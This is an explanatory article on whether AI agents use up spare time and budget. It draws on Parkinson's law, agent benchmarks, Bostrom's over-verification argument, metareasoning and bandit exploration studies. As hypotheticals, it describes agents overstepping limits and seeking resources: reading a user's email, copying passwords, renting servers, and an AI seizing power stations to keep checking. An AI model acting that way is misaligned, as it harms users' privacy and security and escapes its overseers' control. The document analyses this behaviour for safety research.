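# Bounded Effort and Whether AI Agents Fill Spare Time with Activity

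## What it means for an agent to fill spare time

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most agents in use in 2026 are language models that can run programs, search the web and edit files. A user may give an agent more time, computing power or money than its task needs. The agent may then stop when it finishes the task, or it may keep working. The difference matters to people who pay for agents. It also matters to AI safety researchers, because an old argument in their field predicts that capable agents with almost any goal will have a use for more resources.

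Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to merge twelve monthly sales files into one table and write a page on what sold best. The owner gives it until the same time tomorrow and sets no limit on cost. The agent finishes the table and the page in about an hour. It could now report that it has finished, and stop. It could spend a few cents of the owner's money adding up the columns again by a different method, and then do so once more. It could widen the job by drawing charts, forecasting next year's sales or tidying the original files. It could explore, reading the owner's other folders in case something there bears on the sales. Or it could gather resources, say by renting a faster server or by keeping a copy of the owner's passwords for later, which would be a security breach. Each of these except stopping could, on some reading of the instructions, make the result a little better.

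An agent may also leave spare time unused. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how well agents manage their working time, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to work on something for an hour. The agent considers the task complete after ten minutes and sleeps for the other fifty.

### Agents, goals and budgets

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent more fully as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. A goal is the outcome the agent chooses its actions to achieve. The shop's agent gets its goal from a sentence or two of instructions, which don't specify how accurate the table must be or when it counts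 as done.

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, represents a goal by a utility function U, which puts a number on every possible outcome. The expected utility of an action is the value of each outcome it might lead to, weighted by its probability and summed:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the outcomes, and P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action. If a correct table is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, an action with a 95% chance of producing a correct table has an expected utility of 0.95. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the action with the highest total. The formula has no separate term for effort, so the time and money an action uses count against it only if U includes them.

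Language models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a word or part of one, and the number of tokens is the usual measure of how much a model reasons. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

To turn such a model into an agent, developers put it in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the one inside Codex, the company's coding agent. The model responds to the task with either a tool call, such as a command to run, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the model's input and queries the model again. The cycle normally repeats until the model ends its turn by writing a message instead of calling a tool. To wait without ending its turn, the model has to issue a command.

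The budget, or allowance, is the time, tokens, tool calls or money that an agent may use on a task. An open budget, such as the shop owner's day, is far larger than the task needs or has no limit.

Instrumental convergence, an old argument from AI safety, holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. If this applies to the shop's agent, then the rented server has little to do with sales tables, and similar behavior could occur in any job with time to spare. Extra activity could also have more ordinary causes, such as a habit from training or the design of the agent's loop.

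### Parkinson's law

Parkinson (1955), a British historian writing in *The Economist*, opened with a remark that he treated as common knowledge and that is now called Parkinson's law, "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". His example is an elderly lady who takes a whole day to send her niece a postcard, which he says would take a busy man three minutes. She spends an hour finding the card, another finding her spectacles, an hour and a quarter writing, and twenty minutes deciding whether to take an umbrella.

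That is only the opening of the essay, which is mostly about how bureaucracies grow. Parkinson used the name "Parkinson's Law" for his claim that the number of officials rises at much the same rate whether their work increases, diminishes or disappears. He gave two causes. Officials want subordinates and dislike rivals, so an official who feels overworked asks for two assistants rather than a colleague to share the work. Officials also make work for each other, until seven of them are fully occupied producing a letter that one would have written alone. His main example was the Admiralty, where the number of officials rose from 2,000 in 1914 to 3,569 in 1928, while the Navy lost a third of its men and two-thirds of its ships.

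The essay is satire, with a mock formula for the yearly increase in staff, so relying on it as evidence would be a mistake. The personal reading, in which someone with a day to spare takes the whole day over a task, has spread separately through productivity advice. The writer Cal Newport first came across it in Tim Ferriss's *The 4-Hour Workweek* (2007), as a reason to set short deadlines, and was surprised by the bureaucratic argument when he went back to the original essay.

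Both halves of Parkinson's essay are useful for thinking about agents, provided we treat them separately. One describes a lady who spends all the time she already has on a postcard, while the other describes officials who acquire more staff and would do so even with no work to give them.

### The same task with more time

Psychologists took the opening remark more seriously than its author did. In an experiment that TIME reported, the social psychologist Elliot Aronson, of the University of Texas, gave some students 5 minutes to prepare a talk on smoking and gave others 15. He then gave both groups a similar task with no time limit. The students who had started with 5 minutes again took about 5, while those who had started with 15 took 8 on average. Excess time on the first task lengthened the second, even though the 15-minute allowance no longer applied.

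A more direct test is to time people on the same task under different limits. In *More time, more work*, Goswami and Urminsky (2020) gave 116 people a digital jigsaw puzzle and randomly assigned each a limit of 5 minutes, a limit of 15 minutes or no limit. Everybody earned a flat $3 and could leave on finishing, so nobody gained by taking longer. The pieces snapped together only where they fitted, so extra time couldn't produce a better puzzle. The average times were 2.24 minutes with the 5-minute limit, 2.75 with the 15-minute limit and 2.23 with no limit, and the differences were not statistically significant. The half-minute gap for the 15-minute group might be real, and a larger experiment could settle it. But people with no limit were as quick as those with the 5-minute limit, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that work expands to fill the time available.

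Goswami and Urminsky paid a separate group to guess the solvers' average times, with a bonus for accuracy. The average guesses were 3.49 minutes for the short limit and 6.89 for the long one. People evidently expect workers to fill much more spare time than they do, and there is no reason to trust that intuition more when the worker is a machine.

Some experiments have found that people take longer on a task when they have more time. Goswami and Urminsky cite several and note that the conditions for the effect are not well understood. *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law* (Brannon, Hershberger and Brock, 1999) argued that no one had yet demonstrated the law in individuals without artifacts, and tried to do so. Students expected to judge four sets of photographs of faces. Those told before the third set that the fourth was cancelled spent longer on the third than the controls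 did. The result held up in two exact replications and in a further study with different materials. The option of leaving may matter, since the jigsaw solvers could go as soon as they finished. An agent can end its turn at any point, but it gains no free time by doing so, and whatever makes it stop has to come from its training, instructions or software.

For machines, the jigsaw design means running the same task several times from a fresh start and changing only the allowance. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko came close to this. They took 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to software engineering, and had each agent do every task three times, with a different working time in the instructions on each occasion. The longest request was typically 16 times the shortest. Comparing runs of the same task, they fitted a line to runtime and requested time on logarithmic scales, which amounts to

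T ∝ N^b

where T is how long the agent ran and N is how long the instructions told it to run. If b is 0 the request makes no difference, and if b is 1 the runtime rises in proportion.

| Agent | b | Increase in runtime for a 16-fold increase in the request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.24 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.58 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.90 | 12.1 times |

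The longer runs rarely produced better work. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, each agent scored the same at the longest request as at the shortest.

The instructions behind the last row of the table told the agents to work "for a full" 20 minutes, or whatever the period was. An agent that obeys will use that time whether it needs it or not, so the row isn't clear evidence of Parkinson's law. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran every task with no requested duration and no cap. The agents then stopped by themselves after a median of 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 6 for Sol and 10 for Astra, even though Astra stretches its work twelvefold on request. Neither set of runs quite reproduces the shop owner's case, in which the agent is allowed a day but isn't told to use all of it.

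### Three separate questions

The complaint that an agent "uses all the time it gets" can mean several things, which call for different tests. In what follows, n is the least the task needs, B is the budget, and S is what the agent spends.

- Does the agent spend more than the task needs? That is, is S greater than n?
- Does its spending rise when only the allowance rises? That is, does S grow with B while the task and the instructions stay the same?
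- Does it seek resources beyond the allowance? That is, does it act to enlarge B, or to get around it?

The quantity n is hard to determine. A jigsaw is visibly finished, but a sales table is finished when its owner can rely on it, and the number of checks that takes depends on how serious a mistake would be. A common substitute is to compare scores and treat the extra work in a longer run as surplus if a shorter run scores as well. This is reasonable on average but can mislead in a single case, because a check that finds no error may still have been worth making.

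A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. An agent might use three times the effort each task needs, whatever its budget. Some overthinking in reasoning models, where a model keeps reasoning after this has stopped improving the answer, could be of this kind. If so, a larger budget would not change how much the model overthinks.

An agent can also use more time when given a larger allowance because the task needs it. On one computer-use task in the AgentTime suite, Fable 5.1 stopped at a score of 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and reached 100% when asked to work for 60. The task needed more than 15 minutes, so the longer run isn't evidence that the agent fills spare time. Comparing two allowances can test for that only if the smaller one is enough to complete the task.

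An agent can also fill its whole time allowance without wanting anything beyond it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished on time on tasks that needed tools. Near the end of 11 runs, the agent was still making progress or running a job it needed. In 24 it was re-checking earlier work, and in 14 it had apparently finished and was sleeping until the time was up. The sample is small and comes mostly from three benchmarks. Still, an agent that sleeps through its spare time is a poor example of instrumental convergence, since it leaves available resources unused.

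An agent can go beyond its allowance without having any spare time. An agent with ten minutes for an hour's job has a clearer reason to look for more time than one with a day. Instrumental convergence is most relevant to this kind of behaviour, which researchers cannot detect by measuring how long an agent runs. They have to check whether the agent did things the task did not call for, such as asking for more compute, opening accounts or copying credentials.

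An agent can also leave a generous allowance unspent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents on long research projects each had separate budgets for their own tokens, outside computing and time, and could check all three at any moment. Both ended with more than half of their token budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its paper again.

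## Why an agent may never count a finished task as finished

An agent that declares its project complete with seven hours left has judged that more work isn't worth doing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and other writers on AI safety have argued that an ideal agent might never reach that judgment, even when its goal is small and the work appears done, because it can never be quite certain it has succeeded. Their argument doesn't assume that the agent is greedy or afraid of being switched off.

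### The broom and the cauldron

In the Disney film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom goes on pouring until it floods the workshop. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, turns the scene into a decision problem. It gives the broom a deadline and a utility function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm

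U = 0 otherwise

This job looks modest because it involves one cauldron, ends at a set hour, and has no outcome better than a full cauldron. The broom isn't rewarded for each bucket, so it has no obvious reason to overfill.

But the broom can't choose outcomes directly. It chooses actions and ranks them by expected utility, and when the only possible values are 1 and 0, that comes to

EU(a) = P(full | a) · 1 + P(not full | a) · 0 = P(full | a)

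So a broom that maximizes expected utility is maximizing the probability that the cauldron is full. When the cauldron looks full, that probability is high but still below 1, because the broom's cameras may be faulty or its memory of pouring the water may be wrong. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk given at Google, adds that the cauldron might leak, or that "full" might turn out to mean slightly above the brim. Another bucket makes success slightly more likely in some of these cases, so the broom fetches one.

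Arbital's name for the underlying principle is Cromwell's rule, which tells a reasoner not to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to any claim about the world. Evidence alone will never take a careful reasoner to 1. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem reads

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | full) / P(evidence | not full)

A probability of 1 corresponds to infinite odds. An image of a full cauldron may be a million times more likely if the cauldron is full than if it isn't. But that ratio is finite as long as a broken camera could produce the same image. Multiplying finite odds by a finite ratio gives finite odds, so the probability that the cauldron is full stays below 1.

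There can therefore be an endless series of policies, or plans of action, each slightly better than the last and each requiring more effort:

EU(π₁) < EU(π₂) < EU(π₃) < …

The series has no best member, so the broom keeps working until it reaches the limit of the effort it can exert. More generally, according to Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if every prospect it could secure has a better alternative that takes one more erg of energy (a ten-millionth of a joule).

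Arbital uses the word "task" only for a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task. The cauldron goal is limited in space and time but not in effort, so it is not a task either. The definition also covers subgoals. Arbital and Soares both warn that an agent with a properly limited goal might contain a component that tries, for example, to improve memory use as far as possible and so has no point at which to stop.

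### What one more check is worth

The shop owner's sales table can put numbers on this. Suppose that after one check the chance of an undetected mistake in the table is 1 in 10, that every further check cuts this chance tenfold, and that the agent repairs whatever it finds. A correct table is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. After n checks the expected utility is 1 − 10^-n, and the next check adds

(1 − 10^-(n+1)) − (1 − 10^-n) = 0.9 × 10^-n

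| Checks so far | Chance of an undetected mistake | Gain from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0000009 |
| 12 | 10^-12 | 9 × 10^-13 |

Even if the agent kept checking forever, all the checks after the sixth would add only one in a million in total, which would not matter to the owner. But the agent compares the next check with stopping, which gains nothing. After n checks, the next one gains 0.9 × 10^-n, which is never zero, so another check always scores higher than stopping.

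A tenfold improvement from every check is a generous assumption. If the agent runs the same program on the same files, it will get the same answer, so the repeat is worth almost nothing. Different checks can also miss the same error. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent misunderstood the job, for example by not subtracting refunds from sales as the owner does. Adding up the columns again won't reveal this, so the chance that the table is wrong levels off at about 1 in 10,000.

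That doesn't end the checking, but it changes what the agent has reason to do next. It could sensibly ask the owner about refunds. It could also read through the owner's email for hints, which would be less welcome. Once an agent has done the easy checks, the remaining ones tend to involve things further from the original task.

### A million paperclips

A footnote in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) describes an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use extra resources to verify that they meet the specification, then run another batch of tests to make doubly sure, and then another. Bostrom grants that the benefits of further tests diminish steeply. His argument also assumes that acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent and that no other action has a higher expected utility.

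Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a better-known version. A programmer worried about an AI making unlimited paperclips tells it to make exactly one million and then stop. The broom could improve its chances by overfilling, since any level above 90% would do, but the AI can't make extra paperclips to be safe because they would make the total wrong. It can still count and recount. Bostrom argues that a reasonable AI never assigns zero probability to having failed, so it expects more from continuing than from stopping. He allows for exceptions, such as an AI with a special kind of motivation system or a goal that penalizes very wide-ranging effects. Otherwise the AI may convert more and more of the world into equipment for counting paperclips.

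In the over-verification problem, an agent checks a finished task again and again because it can never be quite certain that the task is complete. Bostrom's step from "never certain" to "always better to continue" also needs the premise that checking could change what the agent does, which his own earlier paper helps to bring out. In the standard model, the value of a piece of information is the expected result of deciding with it minus the expected result of deciding without it. That value is never negative, but it is zero if the information could not affect any decision. A recount is therefore worth something only if some possible result would lead the AI to act differently, for instance by making a missing paperclip. An AI with plenty of wire and no deadline can always do that, so the premise holds in Bostrom's case, but it won't hold in every case.

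### Other goals

One reason people don't recount paperclips forever is that they have other things to do. An agent with several goals would similarly stop checking one when the next check was worth less than work on another. This limits the effort it spends on any single goal, but doesn't make it stop altogether. Once it has done the worthwhile work on every goal, it can spend the rest of its budget on ever smaller improvements to all of them. If the shop's agent has to produce a table, a page and a chart, it may be unsure about all three and so have more to check than if it had produced only one.

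In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if an AI has even one goal it is never certain it has accomplished, it will prefer that the universe's resources be used to make it more certain. They add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard or impossible to satisfy fully.

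This is too strong as a general claim. Suppose the shop's agent also gives a value of 0.001 to leaving the owner's other files alone. After three checks that each cut the chance of error tenfold, another is worth only 0.0009, so the agent won't disturb the files to carry it out. A very small preference for leaving things as they are can outweigh an even smaller gain in certainty. The disagreement is then about whether an AI's goals would include such a preference, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

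*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is more optimistic, at least about AIs that are not vastly more powerful than humanity. If an AI wanted a grader to give its work a high score, for example, developers could easily arrange that. An exact maximizer with this preference would keep checking that the grader had recorded the score. Satisfying the preference is more promising for an AI that accepts ordinary evidence of a high score and then stops checking.

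### Risks of the checking itself

Checking on a large scale can backfire. If an AI took over power stations to run more checks, people might fight back, or the AI might cause an accident. If each check cuts the remaining chance of error tenfold, then after twelve checks, another would improve the odds of success by less than one in a trillion. Even a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the result would far outweigh that gain.

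But this reply works only if the agent still has something to lose. An AI that has to produce a million paperclips every year has a reason for caution, because anything that disrupted next year's production would set back its goal. If an AI had to make a million paperclips only once, and has apparently made them, being switched off would lose it only the tiny gain from later recounts. Giving an agent a recurring goal would make the reply stronger, but the agent's job would then never end.

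The reply also doesn't apply to the safer checks, since recounting on computers the AI already has provokes nobody. Even these checks carry some risk. If opening the sales file has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting it unnoticed, the tenfold checks stop being worthwhile after the ninth. An agent could reduce that risk by checking a copy, which would give it reason to continue for longer.

### Deadlines

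A time limit looks like a better remedy. If an AI has to make a million paperclips today, a recount tomorrow can't change whether it succeeded, so the AI gains nothing by recounting. Goals with limits on both scale and time might therefore seem largely free of the over-verification problem.

A deadline limits how long an agent works, but not how much it does in that time. In the cauldron case, the broom has until 1pm, and every bucket it adds before then makes success slightly more likely, so it has reason to use everything it has. The shop's agent, with a day and no cap on cost, could rent a thousand servers and run a thousand checks at once.

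The broom also won't necessarily stop at 1pm. Once its actions can no longer affect the cauldron, they all have the same expected utility, so halting is no better than anything else. Arbital points out that the goal as written doesn't rule out the broom destroying the world after 1pm. Anything the broom has set in motion may also continue. In Arbital's version of the story, the helpers it builds go on pouring water.

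Cromwell's rule also applies to clocks. When its clock reads five past one, the broom can't completely rule out that the clock is fast and that one more bucket might still be in time to count, so a pure maximizer would fetch it.

A deadline affects what is worth starting. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, notes that short time horizons should make long-term investments in infrastructure or intelligence less valuable than direct work on the problem. For example, a broom with an hour left would gain nothing by starting a pumping station that takes a year to build. How much protection a deadline gives depends on what the agent can do before time runs out. A broom with a bucket can do little more than wet the floor, but a very capable AI might do a great deal in an afternoon.

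### A quart of milk

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia that wants only to fetch you a quart of milk from the store "as soon as possible". Gallow says it would be irrational for Sia to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because that would only keep you waiting longer.

That holds until Sia delivers the milk. Afterwards, Sia still can't be certain that the carton holds a full quart or that it reached the right house. If the delivery failed, the sooner Sia finds out, the sooner you get your milk. The goal of delivering "as soon as possible" gives Sia a reason to deliver first and check later, but it sets no point at which the checking should end. The checking would end only if late milk became worthless at some point, and then the goal would have a deadline. In this respect, the milk goal is less bounded than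 the cauldron goal, although it sounds more harmless.

Gallow's example is meant only to show that some goals make it irrational to gather resources in some situations. Gallow says such cases do not count against the claim that resource-seeking is likely. The objection about checking applies only to someone who wants to use "as soon as possible" to make an agent stop.

### What the argument assumes

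The argument that an agent will keep checking a finished task forever rests on three assumptions: the agent tracks probabilities with unlimited precision, it always takes the action with the highest expected utility however small the margin, and its utility function doesn't penalize effort.

Ordinary software has limited precision. The common 64-bit format for decimal numbers can't distinguish 1 − 10^-17 from 1. If the shop's agent stored its probability of success this way, it would see no further gain after seventeen checks that each cut the chance of failure tenfold, and it would stop if its software broke ties in favor of stopping. This safeguard is fragile because the same format can hold positive numbers smaller than 10^-300, so an agent that stored its chance of failure instead could keep seeing a gain for hundreds of checks.

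Designers could set a much coarser limit on purpose. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a set of design principles taken from an online work of fiction, recommends telling the broom that a 99.9% chance of a full cauldron is as good as 99.99%. It also suggests a floor, such as 0.0001%, on the probabilities the system considers. With that floor, the shop's agent would have no reason to continue after seven checks. The principles also recommend that the agent's internal procedures repeat a set number of times or stop after five minutes, and never run until they succeed.

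The endless series of policies is a problem only for an agent that maximizes exactly. Arbital suggests a simple satisficer instead, a broom that accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95, and considers this a genuine task. The broom can never be certain that it has reached 0.95, but this doesn't bring the problem back, because the rule applies to the broom's estimate, and software can compare an estimate with 0.95 without certainty.

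Current language-model agents don't behave like exact maximizers that face no penalty for extra effort. With no time limit, the AgentTime agents typically stopped on their own within 15 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that far more capable systems would show such restraint. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they predict that training an AI to be easily satisfied would change it only superficially. They think that pushing hard towards a goal is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little and then stopping. A lazy AI might also find it easy to build a harder-working one to do its job. They offer no experimental evidence, and their prediction is about superintelligence, so we can learn little from it about the agents people use now.

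Bostrom made the assumption of free effort explicit in 2012. If each check costs the agent anything it cares about, the shrinking gain must eventually fall below that cost, and the agent stops. Some people expect the costs to be negligible for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is assuming something about the agent's desires. Likewise, the shop's owner pays for every check, but the bill will restrain the agent only if the agent's goal takes the owner's money into account.

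## When it pays to stop thinking, checking or exploring

An agent can never be certain that its work is right, but it has a reason to stop if further work takes even a little time or effort. When it should stop depends on whether the likely benefit of the next step justifies the time or effort. Researchers first worked this out for agents deciding how long to think before they act, and the same reasoning applies to agents checking finished work or trying new options.

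### The value of computation

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of metareasoning, which means reasoning about how much to reason. One of its founding papers is *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). In this theory a computation always has a cost, usually in time or energy, and has a benefit only if it leads to a better decision. Looking one step ahead, the value of a computation c is

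VOC(c) = E[value of the best action after c] − value of the best action now − cost(c)

where E means the average over the results that c might have. The agent carries out the computation with the highest value. Once no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to the reasoning of language models.

We can now add a cost to the tenfold checks on the sales table. Suppose each check costs one millionth of what a correct table is worth. After n checks, the value of the next one is

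0.9 × 10^-n − 10^-6

After five checks this comes to 0.000009 − 0.000001, which is positive, so the agent makes a sixth. After six it comes to 0.0000009 − 0.000001, which is negative, so the agent stops.

If a correct table is worth $100 to the owner, a millionth of that is a hundredth of a cent. At a more realistic three cents per check, the agent would stop after four checks. If checks cost only a billionth of the table's value, it would stop after nine. The exact cost makes little difference here, as long as it isn't zero and the agent's utility function includes it.

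The same holds in general. As Hay, Russell and colleagues proved in *Selecting Computations* (2012), if every computation has the same positive cost c, an agent following the best possible policy stops with probability 1. They also found a limit on the average number of computations, N:

E[N] ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

The value of perfect information is how much better the decision would be, on average, if the agent knew everything relevant. If knowing everything relevant would add 0.1 to the average payoff and each computation reduces the payoff by 0.001, the agent will average at most 100 computations.

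This limit applies to the average, and a single run can go on for much longer. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. The agent simulates the second option and keeps a tally of successes minus failures. If each simulation takes little enough effort, it is best to continue whenever the tally is −1, 0 or 1, and the tally can return to zero any number of times. An unlucky agent could put more effort into the decision than it is worth without making a mistake, so one very long run is weak evidence that an agent is bad at stopping.

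Comparing only the next step with stopping can also make an agent stop too early. Suppose the shop's current supplier is worth 0.5, while a new one has a 1 in 5 chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. The agent can ask other shops for references, each of which is independently right three times out of four. One good reference raises the chance that the new supplier is better to 43%, which isn't enough to justify switching, so a single reference is worth nothing by itself. But two good references raise the chance to 69%, which does justify switching. Being able to ask for both is worth about 0.03, before subtracting the effort of asking. Hay and colleagues showed that if looking one step ahead favors continuing, then continuing is right, but that continuing can also be right when looking one step ahead favors stopping. Looking one step ahead is safe for the sales table because each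 check gains less than the one before.

Working out the value of each computation takes computation too. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that deciding how best to deliberate is often harder than the original decision. They propose judging an agent's whole program by how well it performs on the machine it runs on, instead of asking whether each deliberation was ideal. By that standard, a crude rule such as "check twice and stop" could be better than calculating the value of every check.

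### The ticket machine

Costs also limit how long an agent should search for something better. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a post on AI design, describes a hypothetical machine that sells tickets, each printed with a random number between 0 and 1, with all numbers equally likely. A player can buy any number of tickets at a price of c each but can cash in only the best one, for a payoff equal to its number.

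Suppose the player's best ticket so far is x. A new ticket t improves on it only if t is greater than x, and then the improvement is t − x. Averaging over all possible tickets gives

∫ₓ¹ (t − x) dt = (1 − x)² / 2

The player should stop once this gain is no larger than the price of a ticket:

(1 − x)² / 2 ≤ c, or equivalently x ≥ 1 − √(2c)

Each new ticket has a probability of √(2c) of reaching this threshold, so the player buys 1/√(2c) tickets on average.

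| Price of a ticket | Stop at | Average number of tickets | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 |

If a ticket costs more than 0.5, the player shouldn't buy even one. If tickets are free, the player should keep taking them until one shows exactly 1, and so, like the broom, may never stop.

The player maximizes expected utility throughout, but behaves like a satisficer. The economist Herbert Simon studied satisficers, which deliberate until they find a solution that meets a preset "aspiration level". The player's threshold, by contrast, depends on the ticket price. When the price falls from 0.005 to 0.00005, the player buys ten times as many tickets and still spends less in total. If the same is true of AI agents, cheaper computing will make them search for longer, and costs that limit an agent's search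 now may not limit it later. This is one reason some researchers have considered adding a penalty on thinking.

### How a longer future changes the calculation

Exploring is more valuable for an agent that faces the same kind of choice many times than for the ticket player, who cashes in only once, because the agent can reuse what it learns.

Suppose a known option pays 0.5 every round. An untried option has a 1 in 10 chance of paying 1 every round and otherwise always pays 0. With n rounds left, staying with the known option earns 0.5n. Trying the other option once, and then keeping whichever is better, earns on average

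0.1 × n + 0.9 × 0.5 × (n − 1) = 0.55n − 0.45

Suppose an agent has n rounds left and a known option that yields 0.5 points per round. An untried option has a 1 in 10 chance of yielding 1 point every round and otherwise yields nothing. If the agent tries it once and returns to the known option if it fails, the expected total is 0.55n − 0.45 points. This is more than the 0.5n from the known option only if n is greater than 9. The trial gains 0.05 points on average with ten rounds left and 4.55 with a hundred. If the chance of success were 1 in 100, the trial would be worthwhile only with more than 99 rounds left. An agent with many rounds left should therefore try some options that it should ignore when few rounds are left.

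Overexploration means continuing to explore when the expected benefit is smaller than the expected loss. In this example, trying the new option with only five rounds left would be overexploration. Trying it again after it has returned 0 would also be overexploration, however many rounds remain, because one trial is enough to learn what it returns.

Psychologists use the Horizon Task to test whether people respond to this difference. In the version in *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), participants choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. They first make some instructed choices, then get either one free choice or six. The instructed choices are set up the same way in both conditions. Information from the first free choice can improve later choices only when participants have six, so comparing that first choice across the two conditions shows how much the longer horizon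 affects exploration.

The horizon in these examples is the number of later decisions that can use the information, not the amount of time left. The shop's agent has a whole day but only one table to deliver. Reading the owner's other folders might be worthwhile if the agent had to produce a report every month, but it has no later report to improve. With spare time, the agent gives up less by exploring, but it has no more use for what it finds.

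### Language models usually explore too little

Researchers have tested whether language models get this balance right, mostly with multi-armed bandits. A bandit is a set of slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. In each round the player pulls one arm and sees only what that arm pays. Exploitation means choosing the arm that has paid best so far, and exploration means choosing another to learn about it. In most of these experiments the models explored too little.

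Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their main problem, one option gave a reward 60% of the time and four others 40%. In 5 of 10 runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best option in the second half of the 100-round game. UCB, an established algorithm that gives extra credit to options it has seldom tried, failed in this way in 2% of runs. With two of the prompts that asked for a probability for each option, GPT-4 had the opposite fault and was still choosing all five about equally often at the end.

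Only one of the tested setups worked. It gave GPT-4 a hint to explore and a running average of the rewards from each arm, and told it to reason step by step. The model played 40 games of 200 rounds each and failed to choose the best arm at all in the second half of only 3% of them. Without the running averages, this happened in 12% of games.

Some of the early failures had more to do with misreading data than with exploring too little, since a model that can't tell which arm has the best average will choose badly however willing it is to explore. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a record of past payouts and asked them to identify that arm. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, while GPT-5-mini made no mistakes.

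Better reasoning didn't remove the problem. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues' *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested three of Google's Gemma 2 models over 50 rounds with ten arms. The smallest model tried an average of four arms and the two larger ones 6.5, and they tried hardly any new ones after the first ten rounds. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms. The models reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, but even then they picked the arm that looked best so far in 64% of cases. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found a similar gap between reasoning and action. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but how strongly they stated the intention to explore didn't correlate with how rare or novel their choices were.

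The models compare well with people on simple problems. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with human data from two experiments. The first had two arms and ten rounds, and the second had four arms whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds. When the models reasoned before choosing, they deliberately tried the less familiar arm about as much as people did in the first experiment. They still fell short of people in the second, where an arm that was poor earlier could have become the best.

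Newer models have done badly on somewhat richer problems too. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) hid rewards along the branches of a tree, including some branches that start well but never lead to a high reward. GPT-5 found a reward worth 0.58 of the maximum with 36 queries and 0.77 with 60. A few lines of code that choose branches partly at random reached 0.94 and 0.97. Across their tasks, splitting the same budget among several separate runs improved the models' results, although it can't help an ideal explorer on these problems. This is probably because a new run isn't tied to the branch an earlier run chose.

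Other work has found the same early commitment. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds in which to delegate work to one of two peers. In most of the 30 runs, they settled on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that models explored too little in two-armed bandit problems, and that adding randomness to their output barely changed their underlying strategy. One of the paper's two bandit problems is a weak test because both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, so sticking with either one did not reduce the expected reward.

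How much models explore also depends on things that shouldn't matter. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three arms with different labels. When the labels were random strings, the models explored about as much as the UCB algorithm. But when the worst arm was labelled "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3-32B lost 79% of the maximum possible, compared with 16% for random strings. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was less affected, losing 27% with the misleading labels and 15% with random strings. The models also explored much more when payouts were negative, even though the gaps between the arms were the same. This suggests that they respond more to the wording and the numbers than to any estimate of what exploring is worth.

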